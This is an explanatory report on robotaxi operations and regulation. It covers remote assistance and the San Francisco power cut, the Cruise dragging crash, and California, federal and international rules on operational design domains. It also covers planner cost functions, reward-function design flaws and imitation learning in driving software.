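A stopped robotaxi can resume by itself if conditions improve. Otherwise, a remote assistant may advise it, or someone may have to go and move it. Remote assistance can also prevent a longer stop, for instance when the software cannot determine whether it may cross a junction. The assistant looks at the camera feed and confirms or suggests what to do, while the car still drives itself.

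*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 investigation of seven American companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, found that all seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help from remote staff. Tesla's remote staff can also drive a car directly at up to 10 mph. Several companies reported that a vehicle that cannot reach its remote staff in time often moves to a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road.

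Remote assistance can also introduce mistakes. All seven companies told the senator's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the National Transportation Safety Board found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant.

The senator's office was also concerned about connection delays. Waymo reported average delays of 150 milliseconds for its assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those overseas. A stationary car can wait much longer than that if too few assistants are available. In February 2026, according to Waymo, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43 vehicles. This ratio works only if few vehicles need help at once.

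Some invented numbers show how quickly this can change. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour, only 50 requests arrive a minute, so assistants are usually free. Now suppose traffic lights fail across a city and 500 cars each need confirmation after every two minutes of driving. If none had to wait, they would send 250 requests a minute. Even if the assistants helped only these 500 cars, each car would get an answer only every 3.6 minutes and would spend 1.6 of those minutes waiting, perhaps at the front of a line of traffic.

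### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo introduced these requests as a precaution when its service was smaller, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. That day, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

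Waymo (2026) later gave a timeline in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable problems for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed, leaving some cars waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. These cars stopped 1,593 times for at least two minutes, unable to proceed without outside help.

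The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 retrievals. It also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have counted stops as cars. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so the total overstates the problem at dark signals.

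According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It probably missed some because staff were busy with the emergency. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had stopped offering rides, so suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly.

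Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That seems right, because Waymo had designed each car to handle dark signals. The remote assistance that the cars shared ran short, and an ODD written for one car can easily leave this out. For example, it may require a strong data connection but not an available remote assistant. Stalled cars can also block each other. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistants treat each car separately.

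Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals. Its staff can also mark an area as having a power cut, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. These changes deal with power cuts, but an earthquake or a flood could produce a different kind of request from many cars at once. Waymo also submitted procedures for rider safety during operational disruptions, after a request from the commission's staff (CPUC, 2026).

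### When pulling over caused harm

In San Francisco's power cut, cars caused trouble by staying where they were. Two years earlier in the same city, a robotaxi seriously injured someone by moving after it had stopped. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in the next lane and threw her into the robotaxi's path. Koopman reconstructed what followed from investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned. Times are in seconds after the robotaxi hit her:

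- **0:** The car hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph. Its software wrongly classifies this as a side impact.
- **1.78:** The car comes to a stop with the pedestrian underneath.
- **1.83:** The car starts pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition, dragging her along.
- **Within 5:** Remote staff connect to the car's video and audio while it is still moving.
- **5.8:** The software responds to a slipping wheel by starting to slow the car down.
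- **8.8:** The car stops for good.

The 2024 *Consent Order* from NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, puts the dragging distance at about 20 feet. The car might have continued for up to 100 feet if the wheel had not slipped. The order also imposed a $1.5 million penalty because Cruise's first two written reports on the crash omitted the dragging, although Cruise had given the regulator a full video.

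According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software would either pull over or remain stationary after a collision, depending on factors such as the location and severity of the impact. Pulling over can be sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but here the misclassification led the software to choose the wrong response. The fallback relied on the car's perception of its surroundings, which had just failed. The software had lost track of the pedestrian before the impact and did not recognise that she was trapped, although a side camera showed her legs throughout.

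Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At the four million miles a week that Waymo reported in February 2026, that rate would mean one such collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks.

Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move out of the way quickly. He recommends that after a collision, a car wait briefly for remote assistance before moving. The remote staff in this case connected within five seconds, so even a short wait could have prevented the dragging. During a power cut, a car might wait much longer unless remote staff handle collisions first. According to SFCTA, Waymo told a San Francisco hearing in March 2026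 that it had begun prioritising operational problems by urgency, but it declined to say when it would have enough capacity to respond faster.

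## Who sets the domain and enforces it

The company that builds an automated driving system writes its operational design domain. Public authorities decide whether the system may drive there, and they can shrink the domain or withdraw permission. Authorities vary in how much they check beforehand. California examines an application before driverless cars can carry paying passengers, while the US federal government mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

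### Waymo's domain from 2018 to 2026

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether driverless cars may use public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may charge for rides in them. In October 2018, the DMV gave Waymo the state's first permit to test with nobody in the driver's seat. The permit covered city streets, rural roads and 65 mph highways, day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018).

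The California DMV issued deployment permits, which allow a company to sell its service, to Waymo and Cruise on the same day in September 2021 (California DMV, 2021). Cruise's permit had much tighter limits. Its cars could drive only between 10 pm and 6 am, at up to 30 mph, and in no more than light rain and light fog. Waymo's cars could use roads with speed limits of up to 65 mph and were not confined to light rain. Both companies had permission for parts of San Francisco, so the same street could be inside one company's domain and outside the other's.

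The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) describes the later steps. Waymo applied in December 2022 to charge for rides without a safety driver, and the commission agreed in August 2023. The DMV then expanded the domain to parts of Los Angeles and more of the San Francisco Peninsula in January 2024, to San José in March 2025, and to further areas of Northern and Southern California in November 2025. The commission approved passenger service in the areas added last in August 2026, nearly nine months after the DMV approved them.

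A company can operate in a smaller domain than its permit allows. By March 2024, Waymo had approval for paid rides on Bay Area freeways, but it had tested on San Francisco's freeways only with a safety driver, according to Axios' *Waymo receives approval to operate on San Francisco freeways* (2024). It first offered driverless freeway rides to the public 20 months later, as Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025) reported.

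The domain statement that Waymo (2026) filed with the state covers all roadway types, including freeways, and all speed limits. Waymo's cars then showed weaknesses within that domain. In May 2026, Waymo recalled thousands of cars because their software could drive them onto flooded roads. In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 because they could enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep going, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). In November, the DMV removed freeways from Waymo's permit.

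### California's revised rules

The DMV adopted a full revision of its rules on 28 April 2026, with some parts taking effect later, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an applicant has to:

- identify the ODD, and certify that the car is designed to be incapable of driving itself anywhere else
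- list common conditions that the car cannot handle reliably, such as snow, fog or construction zones, or explain how it would safely stop driving itself in them
- test across the intended domain
- describe its safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe

The DMV approves the application if it is satisfied that the cars do not pose an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or injury.

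A company must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one. Most of the case for safety must come from other evidence, because these distances are short. At its February 2026 pace, Waymo's fleet drives 50,000 miles in about two hours. If a system drives n miles without a crash, its crash rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 50,000 miles, that is one crash every 17,000 miles. Spread evenly over the 4,320 permitted combinations in the invented city specification, 50,000 miles would be less than 12 miles for each combination.

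After approval, a company needs new permission from the DMV to add an area, a type of road or a vehicle model, change its operating hours, remove one of its listed restrictions, or raise the maximum speed by more than 15 mph. An increase from 35 to 50 mph therefore needs no new permission, although it doubles the braking distance. New versions of the driving software are not among the changes that require permission, so the DMV approves the domain and the vehicle more than the particular software that drives it.

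The California DMV can respond to a problem by limiting the size of the fleet or the area, road types, weather or hours in which it may drive, or by requiring a person in the car. It can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which its *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can have a hearing within 21 days of asking for one, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime. To have it lifted, the company must submit data on how it has fixed the problem.

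Local emergency officials can also close an area temporarily by sending the company a message. Since July 2026, a company has had two minutes after receiving one to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. During San Francisco's power cut, a dispatcher had spent far longer on hold.

### Federal crash reports and recalls

NHTSA does not approve driving systems before they go on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights but not how software drives. The agency relies on crash reports and recalls to find and correct problems.

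Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report crashes that involve an automated driving system and cause death, injury or property damage. The order does not require them to report mileage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety has criticised this omission because nobody can calculate most companies' crash rates without mileage data. California's revised rules require companies to report both crashes and mileage. The rules also preserve the June 2025 version of the federal reporting requirements within the state, in case NHTSA rescinds its order.

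A recall is the legal procedure for correcting a safety defect. For a robotaxi, the correction is often new software. It normally changes the car but not its domain, so a company can fix how its cars respond to cones and still operate them on freeways. In California, a recall can also affect the company's permit. The company must send the DMV a copy of its defect report the same day it files the report with NHTSA, and the DMV may immediately suspend the affected cars while a recall of their driving system remains open.

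Federal rules on driving behaviour are still at an early stage. The government was working on them in July 2026, according to *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026). An entry in the regulatory agenda published by the Office of Management and Budget describes a plan to seek public comment on how to assess automated driving, using repeatable tests that take account of where a system is the sole driver. Proposals on equipment are more concrete. One would drop the brake pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). Another would introduce cyan lights (Carter, 2026, *NHTSA Proposes Cyan Lights For AVs, And Other Conveniently Tesla-Specific Changes*), but neither proposal would test whether a car can recognise a closed road.

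### The safety case

California defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible, and valid case" that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Much of that wording matches an older British military standard. The case must cover both breakdowns, such as a failed sensor, and harm that occurs when every part works as designed, such as when low sun blinds a camera. It must also address machine learning, cybersecurity and daily operations.

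UL 4600, published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, is a standard for judging safety cases. Philip Koopman led the drafting. The standard lists the subjects a safety case has to address, including what happens when a vehicle leaves its ODD, but does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe particular tests. It also calls for an independent assessment, and for developers to choose measurements that would reveal false claims in the case once the cars are in service.

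The invented city robotaxi has a speed limit of 40 km/h in moderate rain. The table breaks down one claim about the car, that rain does not make it unreasonably dangerous.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| In permitted rain, the car sees pedestrians in time to stop | Track tests and road data on detection distance in the rain | Late detection of people in dark clothing |
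| The car recognises when rain exceeds the limit | Comparison of its monitor with rain gauges | Heavy showers that the monitor misses |
| It then stops somewhere reasonably safe | Fallback tests, including some with a blocked sensor | Stops in fast traffic |
| Remote staff can cope when many cars stop at once | Staffing records and a drill with the whole fleet | Long waits in a citywide storm |

The evidence for the top row needs a number to meet. At 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, with half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s² on a wet road, the car needs:

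11.1 × 0.5 + 11.1² / (2 × 4) ≈ 21 m

If tests show that the system reliably detects pedestrians only within 18 m, the sub-claim fails, and the developer must improve the sensors or lower the speed limit in the ODD.

Setting out the argument in this way exposes assumptions that test results can hide. Waymo's confirmation requests had worked in small power cuts, but a reviewer who saw the staffing claim written down might have asked whether it would hold in a large one. A safety case can still mislead people, because the company that wants the permit writes it and chooses the evidence.

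The California DMV's own checks are limited. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that no single safety standard covers automated driving, so applicants may choose their standards if they explain them. The department asks applicants to describe their evidence, which may be highly technical and voluminous, rather than submit all of it. It may consult outside experts, but the rules do not require it to.

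### Great Britain, the European Union and the United Nations

Under Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. An authorisation covers particular places and circumstances, and a company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives. Withholding safety information can be a crime. Most of the Act depends on further regulations. In June 2025, the government planned to complete these in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

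The EU uses type approval, in which a national authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer can sell it. Regulation 2022/1426 applies this to fully automated vehicles. The manufacturer describes the ODD, and the authority audits the manufacturer's safety management and tests the vehicle. As adopted in 2022, the regulation covered only small series, which for cars means up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year. Member states still decide where robotaxi services may run.

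Under UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, the authorities set much of the domain themselves. The regulation covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorway-type roads. It originally capped their speed at 60 km/h, regardless of what a particular system could do, and a 2022 amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules aimed to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. If adopted then, it would take effect around January 2027 at the earliest, because countries have six months to object.

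Delegates to a UN working group could not agree on whether such a speed cap belongs in the ODD. Meeting notes reproduced in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition* show that China proposed limiting the term to conditions outside the vehicle. SAE agreed and treated a 60 km/h cap as a limit of the system, but the United Kingdom and the Netherlands disagreed. ISO's standard includes the vehicle's own speed. In countries where a company needs approval to change its domain, leaving speed out of the ODD might let the company raise the cap without review. California avoids this problem by listing speed separately.

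| Regime | Who describes the domain | Check before driving | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Company | DMV reviews the application and safety case | Revised rules in force |
| US federal | Company | None for driving behaviour | Crash reports and recalls in force; behaviour rules in preparation |
| Great Britain | Company, subject to the authorisation | Government applies the self-driving test | Act passed; full system planned for 2027 |
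| EU | Manufacturer | Type approval, with an audit and tests | In force since 2022 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Largely the regulation itself | Type approval | In force since 2021 |

### The dispute over self-declared domains

Critics of self-declaration worry that a developer can exclude hard conditions from its domain. It could exclude emergency scenes, for instance, and then say that a collision with a fire engine happened outside the domain. In a July 2026 letter to the industry, NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described driverless cars entering active emergency scenes and failing to respond to flares, smoke and cones. A car that drives around a city all day will meet such scenes even if its developer has excluded them.

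California's certification partly closes this loophole. A developer that excludes emergency scenes must design the car so that it cannot drive itself through them, so the car must be able to recognise them. Excluding a condition can therefore take almost as much work as handling it. The rule is weaker where the car cannot tell that it has left its domain, as with the police officer at the crossing.

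Developers reply that only they know the limits of their sensors and software. The original 60 km/h cap in Regulation 157 supports their argument, since a single cap could not reflect differences between systems. The DMV accepted a practical version of the argument when it dropped a plan to make companies list every route for heavy trucks, after they objected that the lists would be burdensome to maintain. It kept one limit of its own, barring these trucks from most local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less because places such as school zones are complex.

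The developers' argument is a good reason for them to draft the domain, but not for them to judge whether it suits a particular city, which local bodies may know more about. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion because stalled cars could block its trolley tracks, citing the San Francisco power cut. It wanted cities to have a say in whether the service came to them. Waymo argued that city vetoes would create a patchwork of rules. The California Public Utilities Commission's staff rejected the protest as outside the scope of their review, since road safety is the DMV's responsibility and local control is a matter for general rulemaking.

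A very broad declaration, such as "all roadway types", doesn't help a regulator decide which roads need the closest scrutiny, because it excludes none. ASAM's comparison of an imaginary city with an imaginary car suggests a way to divide the work. The city would describe its conditions, such as trolley crossings, fog and floods, and the company would describe what its system can handle. The regulator would then require evidence for the conditions that appear in both descriptions and restrict the system's use in any city conditions missing from the company's.

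## How driving software chooses its actions

An operational design domain sets the conditions in which a robotaxi may drive. Within those conditions, the car's software chooses when to brake, wait or change lanes. The conventional design, called a modular pipeline, splits this work into six consecutive stages. Separate software plans the route and manages the fleet.

### The six stages of the pipeline

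| Stage | What enters | What leaves | How often it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Light, laser pulses and radio waves | Camera images, 3D points, speeds | Continuously |
| Localisation | Sensor readings and a detailed map | The car's position on the map | At least once per plan |
| Perception | Sensor readings | Objects, with their type, position and speed | Several times per plan |
| Prediction | The objects, their movements and the map | Possible paths for each object, with probabilities | About 10 times a second |
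| Trajectory planning | The car's position, the route, the map and the predicted paths | A path with a time for each point | About 10 times a second |
| Control | The planned trajectory | Steering, accelerator and brake commands | At least 10 times a second |

The rates vary between systems. *Dataflow Accelerator Architecture for Autonomous Machine Computing* (2021) describes a Level 4 car that plans and issues control commands ten times a second, while its camera-based perception runs several times faster. At 65 mph, such a car travels about 3 metres between plans.

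The sensors complement each other. Lidar measures shape and distance, radar measures speed even in heavy rain or fog, and cameras capture colours and the text on signs. Waymo's Jaguar cars have 29 cameras, while its newest system has 13, according to the company's *Look under our trunk* (2026). Waymo locates its cars by matching the sensor readings to its own maps, because a car can lose its GPS signal.

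Amazon Science's *How the Zoox robotaxi predicts everything everywhere all at once* explains what happens between perception and planning in a Zoox vehicle. The software draws the scene from above as an image with about 60 layers. One layer might mark pedestrians who are holding a phone, because they tend to behave differently. A neural network then estimates several possible paths for every car, person and dog in the scene, and the planner uses these estimates to decide how to drive.

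Engineers can inspect what each stage passes on, which helps them trace a fault. However, errors can spread from one stage to the next. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner, 2024) identifies this as a drawback. In the Cruise crash, the perception system misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Many developers now use learned models for several stages at once, and Waymo has moved to a few large models, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

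### How far ahead the planner looks

The planning horizon is how far ahead in time a planner evaluates the consequences of its actions. For city driving it is typically about eight seconds. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) set a minimum of eight seconds or 200 metres for Baidu's open-source driving software. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) also used eight-second trajectories, on cars that the developer Motional tested in Las Vegas. Zoox's predictions extend about as far.

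In eight seconds, a car travels roughly 90 metres at 25 mph and 230 metres at 65 mph. An eight-second plan is not quite long enough for a gentle stop from the higher speed. A car braking at 3 m/s² would still be moving at 5 metres per second when the plan ended, and would need about 4 more metres to stop.

The software replaces its plan every tenth of a second, before the car has finished following it, so it can correct a poor guess about what a cyclist will do six seconds from now. A longer planning horizon would require more computation and rely on less certain predictions. Events beyond the horizon do not directly affect the software's choice of trajectory, which is relevant to why robotaxis show no power-seeking.

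### The planning objective

A planner can generate many possible trajectories and choose the one with the best score. One rule-based planner, PDM-Closed, generates 15 by combining five target speeds with three positions (the centre of the lane and one metre to either side). It simulates each trajectory before scoring it.

The cost is usually a weighted sum. *Optimization-based lane-changing trajectory planning in mixed traffic* (2026) lists safety, comfort and efficiency as the typical terms, and Abouelazm and colleagues treat traffic rules as a fourth. For a trajectory τ:

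cost(τ) = w₁C + w₂R + w₃D + w₄L

- C is collision risk, the estimated probability of a crash along the trajectory. Some planners use time to collision instead, meaning how soon two road users would meet if neither changed speed or direction.
- R is rule violations, such as the distance driven across a solid line.
- D is discomfort, usually measured from acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes).
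- L is lost progress, the time or distance lost compared with an unobstructed drive.

The weights w₁ to w₄ convert these quantities into common units. They determine, for example, how much delay the car will accept to avoid a small risk.

Suppose a van has stopped in the car's lane. Waiting behind it costs 8 units of delay. Passing it avoids the delay but carries a collision risk of 1 in 100,000, and a collision costs 1,000,000 units:

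- waiting costs 8
- passing costs 1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10

The car waits. If an oncoming vehicle then turns off and the risk halves, the penalty for passing drops to 5 and the car passes. The two options have equal penalties at a risk of 1 in 125,000. If passing also means crossing a solid line, a rule adds 4 units, which brings the total to 9, and the car waits.

If one unit is one second of delay, these weights make a collision as bad as eleven and a half days of delay. Even with a penalty that large, a fleet can have frequent collisions because it makes the same choice many times. If 4,000 cars each passed ten vans a day at a risk of 1 in 200,000, they would have a collision about every five days. With a single penalty for all collisions, a scraped mirror counts as much as an injured pedestrian. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a partial remedy, which is to make the penalty grow with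 the square of the car's speed.

The short horizon can also leave the car stuck. If the planner counts only the delay in the next eight seconds, at one unit a second, the penalty for waiting never exceeds 8 units, no matter how long the car has already waited. If the risk stayed at 1 in 100,000, the car would stay behind the van until the van moved. Engineers could increase the weight on delay as time passes, but the car would then accept more risk the longer it waited. The car can avoid this by finding another route or asking a remote assistant for help.

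### Limits that progress cannot outweigh

If a planner chose actions by a weighted sum alone, it could drive along the pavement whenever that saved enough time. Planners therefore treat some requirements as fixed limits. Fan and colleagues did this with traffic rules, but let decisions to yield or overtake depend on the situation. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026), a language model adjusts the planner's weights to suit a new situation or request, but when the probability of collision exceeds a set level, the planner adds a very large penalty that the language model cannot change.

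*Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses both limits and weights to choose between the proposals of two planners. It first rejects any trajectory that would cause an at-fault collision within two seconds. It then scores the others from 0 to 1 on avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and driving in the right direction, and multiplies these scores, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Otherwise, the total also depends on time to collision, progress and comfort, which have weights of 7, 5 and 2. If neither planner's proposal passes the first check, the car brakes hard in a straight line.

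In simulated driving, each planner had 25 at-fault collisions on its own, and the combined system had 16. This kind of collision check can miss a collision partly because it assumes that other road users will keep the same speed and direction.

Overly strict limits on collision risk can leave a car stuck. *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems* (2026) notes that human drivers often accept a little risk, whereas a planner that rules out any possible collision may find no acceptable trajectory and stop the car.

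Heim and colleagues measured a similar trade-off by adding constraints to a planner that had learned from human driving. The constraints kept the car on the drivable road and away from other road users. Across 1,602 simulated 30-second scenes, front collisions fell from 5.7 to 0.8 per hundred scenes. The average distance travelled also fell, from 215 to 136 metres, and harsh acceleration or braking became more than three times as common. Some of this was necessary, since a car has to brake to avoid a collision. But when the researchers dropped the requirement to match the original plan's timing and speed, which could conflict with braking, the distance rose to 183 metres and collisions rose to 1.9 per hundred scenes.

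### Routes and fleets

Driving around the block may be better than waiting behind the van or passing it, but the detour takes minutes, so a planner that looks eight seconds ahead cannot evaluate it. The route planner makes that decision instead. According to Waymo, it chooses a sequence of roads before the trip and can change it later, for instance to avoid a blockage or a busy junction, or after the car misses a turn. The trajectory planner then works out how to follow the route. In Baidu's software, for example, the routing module requests a lane change when the car needs one to reach its destination.

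Cars can also share information about routes. Waymo's *Getting ready for more early riders in Phoenix* (2018) described how staff who had confirmed a road closure for one car could alert the rest of the fleet to avoid the road.

Fleet software decides which car serves which rider, where empty cars go and when they charge. *Stay, Reposition, or Recharge* (Afèche, Benjaafar and Zhao, 2026) models these decisions for a company that wants to maximise its expected profit. Waymo's Jaguars have a range of about 250 miles, according to the paper. If a company kept the battery between 20% and 80%, as in one of the paper's examples, a car could drive 150 miles between charges, or four to five hours at 30 to 40 mph. It would therefore need to charge several times a day, sometimes when demand is high.

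In one model, the best policy sets a battery threshold for each location. An empty car below the threshold returns to the depot, while one above it may wait or move to a busier area. The threshold can be higher near the depot because the detour to charge is short. In a case study based on New York taxi trips, taking battery levels into account raised profit by at least 10.5%, and simple rules achieved more than 80% of that gain.

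| Layer | What it decides | Main objectives | How far ahead it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet software | Which car serves, waits, moves or charges | Profit, which depends on fares and empty driving | Hours |
| Route planner | Which roads to take | A quick route that the car can drive | The rest of the trip |
| Trajectory planner | The exact path and speed | Low collision risk, legality, comfort and progress | About eight seconds |
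| Control | Steering, acceleration and braking | Following the planned trajectory closely | A fraction of a second |

With this division, the trajectory planner has no term for fares, so a valuable booking does not make the car more likely to enter a narrow gap in traffic. Commercial pressure can still affect driving through the planner's weights. A company that wants faster trips could increase the weight on delay, and every car in its fleet would take slightly more risk.

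### Reward functions that accepted crashes

Researchers can also train a driving system by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, usually in simulation, and learns which ones earn the most reward. The reward function defines what counts as good driving. It is equivalent to a planner's cost function with the sign reversed, so designers can make the same mistakes in either one.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, looked for mistakes in the reward functions of 19 publications and examined ten in depth. Their simplest test compared the scores for a car that stays parked and one that crashes halfway to its destination. They could calculate these scores for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those scored the crash higher.

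A second test measured how much risk each function would accept. It finds the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked have equal value:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Here G is the total reward for a trip. Suppose staying parked earns 0, a successful trip earns 100 and a crash earns −900. Then p is 0.9, so driving has the higher expected reward as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. If trips are 10 km long and crashes happen halfway, that limit equals one crash every 95 km.

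Even the strictest of the nine published reward functions would have accepted 2,000 times as many crashes per kilometre as Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply. The test shows what the functions would reward, not how often the trained systems crashed. A low crash penalty can help early in training, when a system that drives badly might otherwise learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better driver or raising the penalty as the system improves.

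A reward function can favour hitting the stopped van over waiting. Reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards over a whole trip, so a penalty for waiting can keep growing well beyond eight seconds. If the penalty is one unit for each second of waiting and only 100 units for a collision, hitting the van brings a smaller penalty than waiting once the wait exceeds 100 seconds.

Knox and colleagues also found that at least 13 of the 19 publications rewarded habits that often accompany good driving rather than the results of good driving. One penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an erratic driver. All eight research teams that described their design process had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the system drove acceptably. Weights chosen this way may work badly in situations the team did not test.

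One proposed alternative is to express every outcome in money. If delay costs $18 an hour, one unit, or a second of delay, is worth half a cent, and the million-unit collision in the van example costs $5,000. The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, which is 2.32 billion units. If one collision in a thousand were fatal, deaths would add 2.32 million units to the average cost of a collision. Passing the van at the lower risk would then cost 16.6 units instead of 5, so the car would wait.

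Later work has addressed some of these problems, but Abouelazm and colleagues' 2024 review still found no standard definition of safety, progress or comfort for reward functions. Nine of the publications they reviewed left out comfort. They called for a framework for validating rewards. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) proposes a reward that reflects collision risk as well as actual collisions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) advises designers to define success first and add only the terms they need, because extra terms can conflict.

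Developers can also learn the reward from people. *AI Alignment* (Bagnell, 2024) describes how Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, trains its software to give high scores to expert drivers' choices. Aurora adds fixed rules for rare events, such as a vehicle coming the wrong way on a motorway, because even experts may have no experience of them.

Waymo trains its driving software in simulation with rewards and penalties, and a separate system on the car checks the trajectories the software generates, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). This check can catch some bad choices that a flawed reward encourages. But Waymo doesn't give values for the rewards and penalties, so outsiders cannot use its description to calculate the crash rate they would allow.

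## End-to-end learning and foundation models in driving software

Developers can also train a neural network on recorded driving instead of writing a planner's rules and weights by hand. In some systems, a single network turns camera images into a planned path. Parts of these networks may come from foundation models such as Google's Gemini, which are trained on a broad mix of text and images before being adapted to driving. The conditions such a car can handle depend heavily on its training data, which makes it harder to set the limits of its ODD.

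### Imitation learning and why small errors compound

In imitation learning, each training example pairs a situation with the action an expert driver took. The simplest form, behaviour cloning, adjusts a neural network until its choices match the expert's, much as engineers train a network to label photographs.

Driving is harder than labelling photographs because each action changes what the car sees next. If a network steers slightly too far left, the car ends up closer to the kerb than the human drivers in the training data usually were. The network has few examples of driving from there, so it is more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car even further from the situations in that data.

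*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the classic worst-case calculation, from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell. Suppose the network chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step, the trip has H steps, and every step off course costs one unit. In the worst case, the car never recovers from its first error, so an error at step t costs all H − t + 1 remaining steps. The expected cost is then:

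Hε + (H − 1)ε(1 − ε) + … + ε(1 − ε)ᴴ⁻¹ ≤ εH²

With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 0.001 × 100² = 10 lost steps. The sum itself is about 4.9, because there is a 9.5% chance of at least one error, and the first error leads to about 51 lost steps on average. If the car recovered immediately from every error, it would lose only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 steps on average. Doubling the trip length doubles this figure but quadruples the worst-case bound.

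At ten steps a second, 100 steps take ten seconds. A twenty-minute ride has 12,000 steps, for which the formula gives 144,000 lost steps. That is more than the ride contains, so the bound shows only that the whole ride could go wrong. Real cars usually do much better, because a car that drifts a few centimetres can steer back if its network has learned how.

### Training on the network's own mistakes

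One remedy is to let the partly trained network drive, ask an expert what it should have done in the situations it got into, and add the answers to the training data. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced one such method, DAgger, and showed that the expected number of mistakes grows only linearly with the length of the task. This helps when recovery is possible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that, in the worst case, asking the expert for more answers gives no improvement over behaviour cloning.

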